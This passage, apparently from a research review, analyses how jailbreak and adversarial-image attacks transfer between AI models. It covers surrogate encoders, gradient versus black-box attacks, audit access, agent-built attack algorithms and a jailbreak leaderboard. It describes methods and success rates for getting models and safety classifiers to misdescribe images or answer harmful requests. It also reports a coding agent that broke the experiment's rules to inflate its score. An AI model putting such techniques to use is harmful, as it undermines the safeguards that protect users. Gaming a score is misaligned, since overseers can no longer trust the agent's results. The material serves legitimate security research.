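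On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stable version of Wu's prompts worked 16.1% of the time and the sensitive version 25.5%. An attacker who sent both would succeed on 37.5% of requests if the two versions succeeded independently, but on only 25.5% if the stable prompts worked only where the sensitive ones did.

An attacker who reads the target's replies may learn from them what to change in the next attempt. Cisco tested single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation on eight open-weight models. The average success rate was 13.11% for single messages and 64.21% for conversations, almost five times as high.

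Part of that gain may come from making more attempts. By the formula above, between seven and eight independent attempts, each with a 13.11% chance of success, would also reach 64.21%. A study would need to have both attackers send the same number of messages to separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition.

Cisco's comparisons did not test transfer, so the 13.11% figure does not estimate how often an attack built on a surrogate works. An attacker in a transfer test also sends only one message, but may have spent hours optimising it beforehand, which could partly make up for not seeing the target's replies.

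## Do adversarial images transfer between models that read images?

An attacker can alter a picture to jailbreak a model or to make the model misdescribe it, for example by calling a photograph of a monkey "a hen". Misdescription attacks built on small public models now work on more than half of the pictures tested against recent commercial chatbots. Image jailbreaks have transferred much less reliably.

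In a vision-language model, a connector (the projector in Gupta's experiments) links an image encoder to a language model. To cause a misdescription, an attack only has to make the encoder produce vectors that represent "hen", because the language model will then describe a hen as usual. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to make the language model produce text it would normally refuse to produce.

### One public model as the surrogate for many

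*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that uses a single public model, CLIP, as its surrogate. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It can sort pictures into any categories an attacker types in, by choosing the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. The attacker therefore needs only the target's list of labels, whereas early transfer attacks between classifiers usually needed a surrogate trained for the same task as the target.

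UnivIntruder looks for one pattern v that will turn any picture into, say, a hen. If E is the image encoder and T the text encoder, the attack compares two directions:

image direction = E(x + v) − E(x)

text direction = T("hen") − T(original label)

The search adjusts v until the first direction points the same way as the second and away from the directions for the other labels. Using differences mostly cancels out quirks that the sample pictures share, such as a slight blue tint, because they affect both E(x + v) and E(x). The researchers also shifted, rotated and partly covered the pictures at random during the search, which discourages patterns that depend on the fine details of one model.

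The attack was tested on 85 image classifiers that had not been used to build it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.5% of the altered images on average. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the average was 67.1%. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, and changes that large are often visible. When the limit was halved, the success rate in a CIFAR-10 test fell from 96.3% to 71.1%.

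The smaller limit also applied in the tests on commercial services. The researchers submitted 100 altered ImageNet photographs by hand to each service, always with "hen" as the target, and asked the chatbots to classify the picture. They sorted the replies as follows:

| Reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Names both the hen and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
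| Names something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Names both, but describes the hen as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Names only the real subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

Xu, Dai and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. If only answers that miss the real subject altogether count, GPT-4o's rate is 16%. The rates for image search services were 53% for Google, 68% for Taobao, 79% for JD and 84% for Baidu, but these include results that merely resembled a hen or belonged to a similar category.

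The attack is universal, transferable and one-shot even on the strict count, because the researchers prepared the pattern without using any replies from the services. But they tested only one target category on the commercial services, and all three chatbots are now old.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide more recent figures in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They built a separate alteration for each picture, so their attack is not universal. They used five small public models as surrogates, and each alteration pulled the picture's vectors towards those of a second, randomly chosen picture. The limit on pixel changes was the same as in UnivIntruder's commercial tests.

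In August 2026, researchers sent 1,000 altered pictures to each of five commercial models and asked for a short description. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of pictures with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. It succeeded on 55.7% and 59.6% with the other two models, which are smaller versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison reached 32.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.3% on Claude Opus 5, so how vulnerable a model seems depends heavily on the attack.

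An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o gave the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the second picture a similarity score of at least 0.5, which roughly means that they share a main subject. The average score on GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.509, so many of the descriptions probably matched in subject but not in detail. The scoring was still strict enough to reject unrelated pictures. In the same group's main test on six slightly older commercial models, the weakest attack succeeded on about one picture in a thousand.

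### Why a widely reused encoder makes a good surrogate

Developers often build a vision-language model around an existing image encoder instead of training a new one. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists LLaVA and OpenFlamingo as using the same version of CLIP, while BLIP-2 uses a related encoder called EVA-CLIP. If a target contains an exact copy of the surrogate's encoder, an altered picture produces the same vectors in both. The attacker then has white-box access to the target's encoder, even if the rest of the model is secret.

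An attack can also transfer to encoders that are only similar to the one it was made on. Encoders trained on pictures and captions learn to represent much the same subjects, so a change that makes one represent an image as a hen may do the same to another. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents that read images, includes a small test in which the success rate fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The researchers describe the test as preliminary, but such a drop would be expected if the attack relied partly on features peculiar to CLIP and partly on features that all four encoders share.

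Attackers now mostly use CLIP models as surrogates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists the surrogates used in five recent misdescription attacks. Three attacks used only CLIP models, and the other two used three CLIP models and two non-CLIP models.

The attack method matters as well as access to CLIP. When Xu, Dai and colleagues ran three earlier attacks with the same CLIP model as the surrogate, average success on ImageNet classifiers was between 9.4% and 28.2%, compared with 69.7% for UnivIntruder. (The 69.7% average gives each type of network equal weight, so it differs slightly from the 67.1% above.) UnivIntruder still reached 65.0% when they replaced CLIP with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP. Removing the random shifts and rotations reduced success far more, from 77.6% to 2.4% on one family of classifiers.

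Companies seldom say which image encoder a commercial chatbot uses, so when the attacks succeed on GPT or Claude models, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is a shared component or similar features learned by separately trained encoders.

### The search for image jailbreaks that transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open-weight models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models combined several image encoders with language models from families including Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the researchers could vary one part at a time. If a shared encoder were enough for an attack to transfer, image jailbreaks should transfer well between models that have the same one.

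The researchers looked for a single image that would make a model answer many harmful requests. They used the same kind of loss as Zou and colleagues, but adjusted an image instead of a suffix. They tried three sets of requests and answers, including one in which every answer began with "Sure" and one with varied answers written by a language model. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

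The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it was built on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Changing the starting image or the set of requests made no difference.

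They then built three images, each against eight models at once, because earlier studies of classifiers and text attacks suggested that using several surrogates would improve transfer. Each image jailbroke all eight models it was built on, even on new requests, but failed on every other model. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so requiring an image to work on all eight doesn't seem to have restricted the search much.

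The group went on to test pairs of models that were almost the same, and finally found some transfer:

- They took four models that started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra training data they had received. An image built on the first raised the score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.
- They built an image on a model that had been through its training data once, then tried it on later copies of the same model. The effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack.
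- They compared two models that started from identical weights but whose connectors had been trained differently. In one, the connector and the language model learned together. In the other, the connector learned alone first. The image did not transfer at all.

In the last experiment, the researchers combined surrogates that were all near copies of the target. An image made with eight of them worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack would. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained alone first, which resisted even an image made with eight near copies of it.

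The connector therefore seems to matter a great deal, which may explain why misdescription transfers when jailbreaking doesn't. Every developer trains the connector to pass on what a picture shows, so vectors that mean "hen" should reach each language model as a hen. That training doesn't cover the vectors that happened to jailbreak one model, so two connectors may turn them into quite different inputs for their language models. Gupta and colleagues' account of attacks on representations, described earlier, supports this explanation.

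Another possible reason, suggested by Schaeffer and colleagues, is that an image gives the search too much freedom. The number of possible images at the size they used has nearly two million digits, compared with about 100 for a 20-token suffix, so the search can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of eight models at once. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jia's group had well over 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible alterations by the same count, and theirs transfer to commercial models. The number of possible images matters less than whether the search favours images that different models interpret the same way.

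The researchers don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks. They say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that a different optimisation method might have changed the result.

### A single image that works on several open models

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tried restricting the search. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses one 7-billion-parameter surrogate, Qwen2-VL. It moves, turns and resizes the image at random during the search and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards replies with the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks required an exact sequence of words.

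The resulting images contain shapes that look a little like letters. The researchers suggest that these shapes transfer because developers train vision-language models to read text in pictures, which would make the shapes meaningful to many models. That would also fit the explanation based on connectors.

UltraBreak rewords the request as well as adding an image, so the researchers also tested the text without the image. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. The researchers tested the open models on requests from AdvBench and the commercial models on smaller, mixed sets, so the two groups' rates are not comparable.

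| Target | Plain request | Attack text, no image | Attack text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4 | not reported | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0 | not reported | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | not reported | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | not reported | 16.0 |
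| GPT-5 | 24.0 | not reported | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | not reported | 20.0 |

LLaVA has the highest success rate, but this is almost no evidence that the image transfers, because the text alone worked nearly as well. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, where the text alone worked on about 4% of requests on average and adding the image raised this to about 46%. The two Qwen models are from the same family as the surrogate, though Cui and colleagues point out that they came from separate training pipelines. GLM comes from a different developer.

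In the same test, two older image jailbreaks succeeded on an average of 5.6% and 5.2% of AdvBench requests across the five open targets, no better than the 6.0% for plain requests with no attack. Schaeffer's negative result therefore still seems to hold for the kind of attack that group tried, but UltraBreak shows that a better-designed search can produce an image that works on some unrelated open models.

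### Why the rate without an attack matters

GPT-5 answered 26% of requests with the attack and 24% of the same requests without it, a gain of two percentage points, so reporting the 26% alone would be very misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered fewer requests with the attack than without it.

The differences are also too small to interpret with confidence. Cui and colleagues don't give the number of requests, but all their rates for these two models are even-numbered percentages, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, GPT-5 answered 13 requests instead of 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10 instead of 15. The two older attacks also lowered Claude's rate, to 20% and 16%. An odd-looking image or an unusually worded request may have made Claude more cautious, although with so few requests the drop could be partly chance.

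The rates of 24% and 30% for plain requests may seem high for models trained to refuse, but the requests might have been fairly mild, since the same team left out the most harmful ones when testing the smaller commercial models. An automatic judge may also count some acceptable answers as harmful. Mild requests and misjudged answers would both raise the rates with and without an attack, so comparing the two rates removes much of the error.

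Even that comparison may not show how many new requests the attack got the model to answer. A rise from 12 answers to 13 could mean that the model answered one new request, or that it answered several new ones and refused almost as many that it had answered before. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting how many of the initially refused requests the model answered once the image was added.

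This correction matters far less in misdescription tests. A model will hardly ever describe an ordinary photograph of a monkey as a hen, so the rate without an attack is close to zero.

### Is the surrogate too small?

Cui and colleagues suggest that UltraBreak failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because those models are much larger than the surrogate. As evidence, they tested images built on the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL against the 3-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The attack generally worked better with the larger surrogate and worse on the larger targets.

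Results from two surrogates in one family are weak evidence for a claim about models many times their size. Larger models may also have had more thorough safety training, which would make them harder to jailbreak with attacks developed on a surrogate of any size.

Other results suggest that size is at most part of the problem. Most of the models in Schaeffer's study had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, yet images did not transfer between them, so matching the target's size is not sufficient. Jia's surrogates were all smaller than Cui's, but images made with them still changed what two very large models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reported seeing. A small surrogate may be less able to overcome a large model's refusals, but then a larger surrogate would help only if it refused in a similar way to the target.

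*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) reports much higher success rates on commercial models, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as a surrogate. Its images succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request inside the picture, succeeded on 17.3% and 19.7%, respectively.

If these figures hold up, using a small surrogate does not prevent an attack from transferring. But they are not one-shot success rates, because the attacker has to query the target before building the final attack. The method trains two small classifiers on each target's replies to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will refuse an image, and the other predicts whether its answer will be harmful.

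On the commercial models, Zhang and colleagues compare their attack only with FigStep, and they don't report how often those models answered the plain requests. The omission matters because the requests include financial advice and legal opinions, which a chatbot might reasonably give without an attack. The attack's success rates on GPT-5.6 were particularly high in those two categories, at 59.8% and 56.1%. Cui's team had removed both topics from one of its tests because models differ in whether they treat answering as harmful.

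Their tests on open models are easier to interpret because they include the same requests as plain text, which worked about 5% of the time on both InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. Images built on Qwen3-VL worked 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 78.6% on Gemma 3. An earlier method, FORCE, reached 66.1% and 74.6%. Zhang's group describes FORCE as making the attack depend less on features peculiar to the surrogate, so most of this transfer apparently did not require classifiers trained on the targets' replies. These are more signs that Schaeffer's result does not extend to every newer method, at least between open models.

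Researchers with enough computing power could test Cui's suggestion by building UltraBreak images on small and large models from one family, then sending them to the same commercial models along with the plain requests. Open-weight vision-language models with more than 70 billion parameters already exist, and Jia's group used two of them as targets. If the gain over the plain requests rose steadily with the size of the surrogate, the size gap would be a good explanation. If the gain stayed near zero, differences in safety training or in how the models process images would be more likely causes.

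## What can a tester do with a model's weights that an API does not allow?

Almost every attack described so far began on a downloaded model. Having the weights also helps researchers and auditors look for weaknesses before attackers find them.

### Information per step

Suppose a tester wants the gradient of the loss for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the picture is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the API reports probabilities, the tester can raise one number at a time by a small amount h and measure how the loss changes:

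∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. The tester needs one query for the original picture and one for each altered version, or 150,529 queries in all. With the weights, a program can get all 150,528 slopes by running the picture forward through the network once and then working backwards through the layers.

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard estimate for language models, in which a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass. If the same holds for an image classifier, calculating the gradient from the weights takes as much computing as three forward passes, and estimating it through the API takes about 50,000 times as much. A ten-step attack needs a new gradient at each step, so through the API it would take 1.5 million queries for one picture, or about 42 hours at ten queries a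 second.

Changing one value at a time is the slowest way to estimate a gradient from queries. Other methods change many values together and get a rough estimate from fewer queries. But they still need many queries to approximate a gradient that anyone with the weights could compute more precisely (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

An API that returns only a label provides much less information. One label out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits. The fast gradient sign method needs one bit for each of the image's 150,528 values, to specify whether to raise or lower it. If those bits were independent, even a perfectly designed series of queries would need about 15,000 labels to supply them. In practice, a tiny change to one pixel hardly ever changes the label, so nearly all the replies would be the same.

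Chatbots that return only text pose a similar problem. Suppose a change to a suffix raises the probability that the model starts to comply from one in a million to one in a thousand. With the weights, the tester can see the loss drop from 13.8 to 6.9 and keeps the change. Through a chat window, both versions almost always get a refusal, and the tester would have to send the better one about a thousand times to see it work once.

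With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and one backward pass ranks them all. By default, GCG keeps the 256 highest-ranked tokens at each position, or 5,120 replacements in all, and tests 512 candidates drawn from them. If an API reported the probabilities of the target text's tokens, a tester could also measure 512 candidates through it, but would have to choose them without the gradient.

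Panfilov's group roughly measured how much gradients help. They tested 33 published attack methods, with the same computing budget, on making five open-weight models output random ten-token sequences. GCG, which uses gradients, ended with an average loss of 4.43 (lower is better). The four methods that the paper classes as gradient-free ended between 10.51 and 15.73.

Some methods that use gradients did as badly as the gradient-free ones. The researchers had also removed the jailbreaking parts of several methods, including two gradient-free ones. The test therefore compares ways of searching for tokens, and a gradient-free method could still jailbreak a chatbot well.

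### Volume, repeatability and separate parts

An API provider can limit how many queries a tester sends per minute, charge for each one, and close the tester's account for sending suspicious requests. A tester who downloads the model avoids these restrictions but has to pay for hardware.

A tester with the weights can run very many prompts through the model. In the random-token experiments, each attack could use 10¹⁷ basic calculations on a model with about 7 billion parameters. By the paper's formula, one forward pass over the 15 suffix tokens and 10 target tokens takes about 2 × 7 billion × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ calculations, so each attack could use the equivalent of about 286,000 forward passes. One series of 100 experiments, with five targets in each, could use the equivalent of about 143 million. Sending that many odd-looking prompts to a commercial service would be expensive and hard to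 hide.

Downloaded weights also stay the same. A company can update or retire the model behind an API, and outsiders then can't repeat an earlier test on it. Panfilov and colleagues could compare attack methods published between 2019 and 2026 on identical copies of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Anyone repeating such a test still has to run the model in the same form. This group compressed its largest target by storing each weight in four bits, which might slightly change how the model responds.

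With the weights, a tester can also read a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a chatbot changes its answers once a user claims to be conservative or liberal. Through an API, the auditor can only compare replies. With access to the activations, they can train a simple classifier to guess the user's stated politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't using the information. This evidence is imperfect, because the model might store the information in a form that the classifier misses.

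A tester can also fine-tune the model to check whether a harmful ability is gone or only hidden. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can restore abilities that the developer trained the model not to show.

Finally, the weights let a tester examine a model apart from the filters around it. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a service's filter, and half of those then work on the model. A customer sees a success rate of 10%, and would see the same rate if only 10% got past the filter and all of those worked. The two cases call for different repairs, because the model resists half of the attacks that reach it in the first case and none in the second. A tester who could run the filter and the model separately would know which case it was.

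Some safety filters are open-weight models, so a tester can download one and attack it on its own, which outsiders can't do with a closed service's filter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, for example, takes a safety policy and a message and classifies the message as safe or unsafe.

### Do audits need this much access?

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries can't be rigorous. They distinguish several levels of access, and the table shows which tests each level allows.

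| Test | Replies only | Replies and probabilities | Any computation, run on the developer's servers | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, hand-written attacks, transferred attacks, gradient-free search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search guided by probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-based attacks, attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
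| Copying the parameters | No | No | No | Yes |

An auditor can therefore run all of these tests without taking a copy of the weights. Casper's group calls this "de facto white-box" access. They argue for giving auditors more access, which a developer could do without publishing anything. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

An auditor can find a model's failures by querying it but can't rule them out. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 requests at random and the model handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on less than 0.1% of such requests. That may be reassuring for ordinary use, but attackers don't draw requests at random, and there are so many suffixes an attacker could add to a request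 that a random sample would almost certainly miss the few that work.

Gradients give the auditor a much better chance of finding those few. Casper et al. add that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found using open-weight models, citing Zou et al. That study is a reasonable example for GPT-4 but a poor one for Claude 2, which resisted its suffixes almost completely.

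The group also recommends attacking a model's activations directly. If no change to the activations up to a certain size causes a failure, then no input that changes them by less than that can cause one. But real inputs may be unable to trigger a failure found this way. Gupta's experiments showed that attacks on a model's representation seldom transfer to independently trained models, so this kind of test reveals more about the model being tested than about others.

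Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the best case for relying on queries. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model, partly because this exposes no trade secrets or private data. Auditors can also use the same test on many systems, even after a developer changes a model's internal design, and testing takes few enough resources to repeat often. They can try situations that haven't arisen yet. Black-box access also lets them examine the model people will actually use, which matters because the same training data or training method can produce models that behave quite differently.

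They compare black-box testing to crashing a car, and access to the weights to crashing it and also inspecting every component. They accept that black-box testing is sometimes not enough, because an auditor may also need, for example, probabilities or evidence of what the developers intended. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test, so that the claim being tested determines how much more access the auditor needs.

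The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because query access can be a sensible minimum and still be insufficient. They also address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires companies to check automated hiring tools for bias. Such a check concerns how a tool treats people on average, which queries can measure well. An optimised attack is a rare worst case, so Casper's argument that query access is insufficient applies more strongly to it.

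Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights, and that people have written some of the most effective prompts by hand. They reply that people and black-box searches often produce readable prompts, while gradient searches find gibberish that no one would think of trying. An auditor who used only one approach would therefore miss failures that the other finds.

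Wider access could also lead to a leak. Casper's group suggests letting auditors work remotely through a special interface, or on site in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some of the internal values they might request.

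### Coding agents that improve attack algorithms

*Claudini* is recent research that relies on having the weights. Panfilov and colleagues gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack methods, the results of each, and a script that tests any new method with a fixed amount of compute. The agent reads the results, then writes a modified program that searches for attacks, rather than writing the attacks directly. It runs the program, checks the score and tries again.

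In one experiment, the agent developed attack algorithms against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B using a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 new requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% of the requests past the safeguard, compared with 47.5% for the best of 33 existing methods. The agent's rates are probably slightly too high because the researchers picked each run's best algorithm by its success on those same 40 requests, though they also picked the best existing method for the comparison.

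In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms on the random-token task with three small models, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma. The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Meta trained this model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is asked to process. An attack succeeded if the model ignored its user's instruction and printed "Hacked". The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best existing method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded on 82%.

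The paper says that its methods "transfer directly" to Meta-SecAlign-70B, meaning that the algorithms carried over, but no suffixes from the three small models did. For each test case, the algorithm searched for a new suffix using Meta-SecAlign-70B's own gradients. The paper confirms that its methods work only with gradient access to the target, so the 100% is a white-box success rate and doesn't show how often a finished attack transfers.

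It might also be a little lower for someone typing into a text box, because the researchers fed the model token numbers instead of text, and some of those sequences become different tokens when converted to text and back. They also tested the model in its compressed four-bit form.

The figures have changed since Panfilov and colleagues published an earlier abstract:

| Target | Earlier abstract: agent's method | Earlier abstract: best existing method | Latest version: agent's method | Latest version: best existing method |
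|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40% | 10% or less | 80% | 47.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 82% |

The existing methods do much better in the latest version of the paper. On the safeguard model, the agent's success rate is now 1.7 times that of the best existing method, down from at least four times. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, its lead has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18. An appendix still gives an older figure of 40% for an algorithm that reaches 75% in the main results.

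The improvement varied between models too. On new random-token targets, the agent's two best algorithms had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. But on Llama 2, one of the models the agent had practised on, they had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, worse than the 3.05 for a tuned version of plain GCG.

Panfilov and colleagues found little that was new in the agents' algorithms. The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted their settings, and they depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on its practice targets when it had the whole library, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access.

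Claude sometimes cheated. After running out of real improvements on the safeguard model, it began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. These changes lowered the score on the practice request but didn't help on new ones. The researchers could detect this because they had held back other requests.

The agents could work this way because every attempt returned a precise score. With a text-only API, most early versions of an algorithm would have produced only refusals, so an agent would have had little basis for comparing them.

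### A million games against KataGo

A downloadable model can help an attacker even without gradients, as the attack on KataGo shows. KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their attack is a way of playing that responds to the opponent's moves, unlike a suffix or an altered picture.

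The researchers gave their program what they call grey-box access. It could run KataGo's neural network on any board position and see the output, but it couldn't use the network's weights or compute gradients from them. It also started from random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's.

Having their own copy of KataGo still helped the researchers a great deal. To plan each move, the attacking program ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, typically examining about 600 positions. An online opponent would have revealed only the moves it played. KataGo's developers had also published its earlier, weaker networks, so the attacking program could start with those and move on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

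The attacking program first learned to beat KataGo, after about 92,000 games, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo planned ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about passing and trained again. After about 1.01 million games, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, the program had learned to win by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

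This strategy won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo's predictions often had it winning until just before it lost the ring. The attacking program was generally poor at Go, and even amateurs could beat it.

The researchers later examined KataGo's activations, which does require access to the network's internals. They compared two boards that were identical except for a single stone that completed a ring. The activations were similar until the 26th layer, where a few groups of values differed sharply. Further training against the attack changed some of the same values. Playing more games would not have shown where in the network the problem lay.

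The trained attacking program transferred poorly. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The wins are probably not luck, since even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacking program was handicapped partly because it still planned as if its opponent were KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

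One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the program's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running, and also beat Leela Zero. Other players used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. These wins aren't one-shot transfers, because a person can notice that an opponent isn't falling for the trap and try again elsewhere on the board. But they show that the weakness was more common than the 6.1% and 3.5% suggested. The trained program may have overfitted to KataGo.

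## Could these attacks have been found without open weights?

When people credit open weights with an attack, they may mean that researchers used the weights to find it, that the weights made it easier to find, or that nobody would have found it otherwise. A paper's methods section usually shows whether its researchers used weights. Showing that the weights saved effort requires a comparison with a search that didn't use them. The claim that weights were necessary is the hardest to prove, and a single comparable attack found without them is enough to refute it.

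Whether these attacks could have been found without open weights depends largely on what counts as a comparable attack. Finding Zou's exact suffixes took gradients, because nobody would have typed one by chance. But a company that wants its chatbot to refuse a dangerous request has to worry about any input that gets the answer, whether it is gibberish or plain English.

### Attacks optimised with gradients

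Gradient-based attacks require a model's weights, and the previous section showed that having the weights makes these attacks far easier to find. But the weights don't have to be public. Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups trained their own networks, and Papernot's group trained a surrogate on an online service's answers. A company with a closed model could also run GCG on it and try the resulting suffixes on a competitor's chatbot.

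A language model costs far more to train than a digit classifier. The surrogates Zou's group used, Vicuna and Guanaco, existed only because Meta had released LLaMA. Without LLaMA or something like it, the group would probably have needed a company's cooperation, and the results might have come later or stayed private. Open weights may therefore have been necessary for the group in 2023, even though others could have found such attacks without them.

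The case that open weights are necessary is currently strongest for image attacks. Jia's group altered pictures using only five small public models, and GPT-5.6 Sol misdescribed more than half of them. Without public encoders, an attacker would first have to train similar ones on a large collection of captioned pictures, which is feasible for a well-funded organisation but not for most individuals. The case is weaker for text, because GCG's suffixes now seldom work on commercial chatbots, and the higher success rates that Wu's group reported may depend a good deal on the readable jailbreaks its search started from.

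Automated attacks don't always need weights, either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al.) describes an automated method that found universal jailbreaks with only black-box access. But a black-box search depends on the target's replies, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants to submit an input only once.

### Combinations of known techniques

People were writing jailbreaks in ordinary language without gradients, so the claim that open weights are necessary looks weak for attacks of that kind. The best recent evidence comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well four commercial models resisted combinations of known jailbreak techniques. The tests used only API access and excluded GCG and every other method that adjusts an attack to its target.

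The team assembled 67 techniques, adapting most from published papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few itself. These can be combined in more than 10⁸ ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model, with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

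Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and drop it if it works on fewer than half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, with the same cut-off.
3. Try it on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and count it as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of them, or 54.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
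|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

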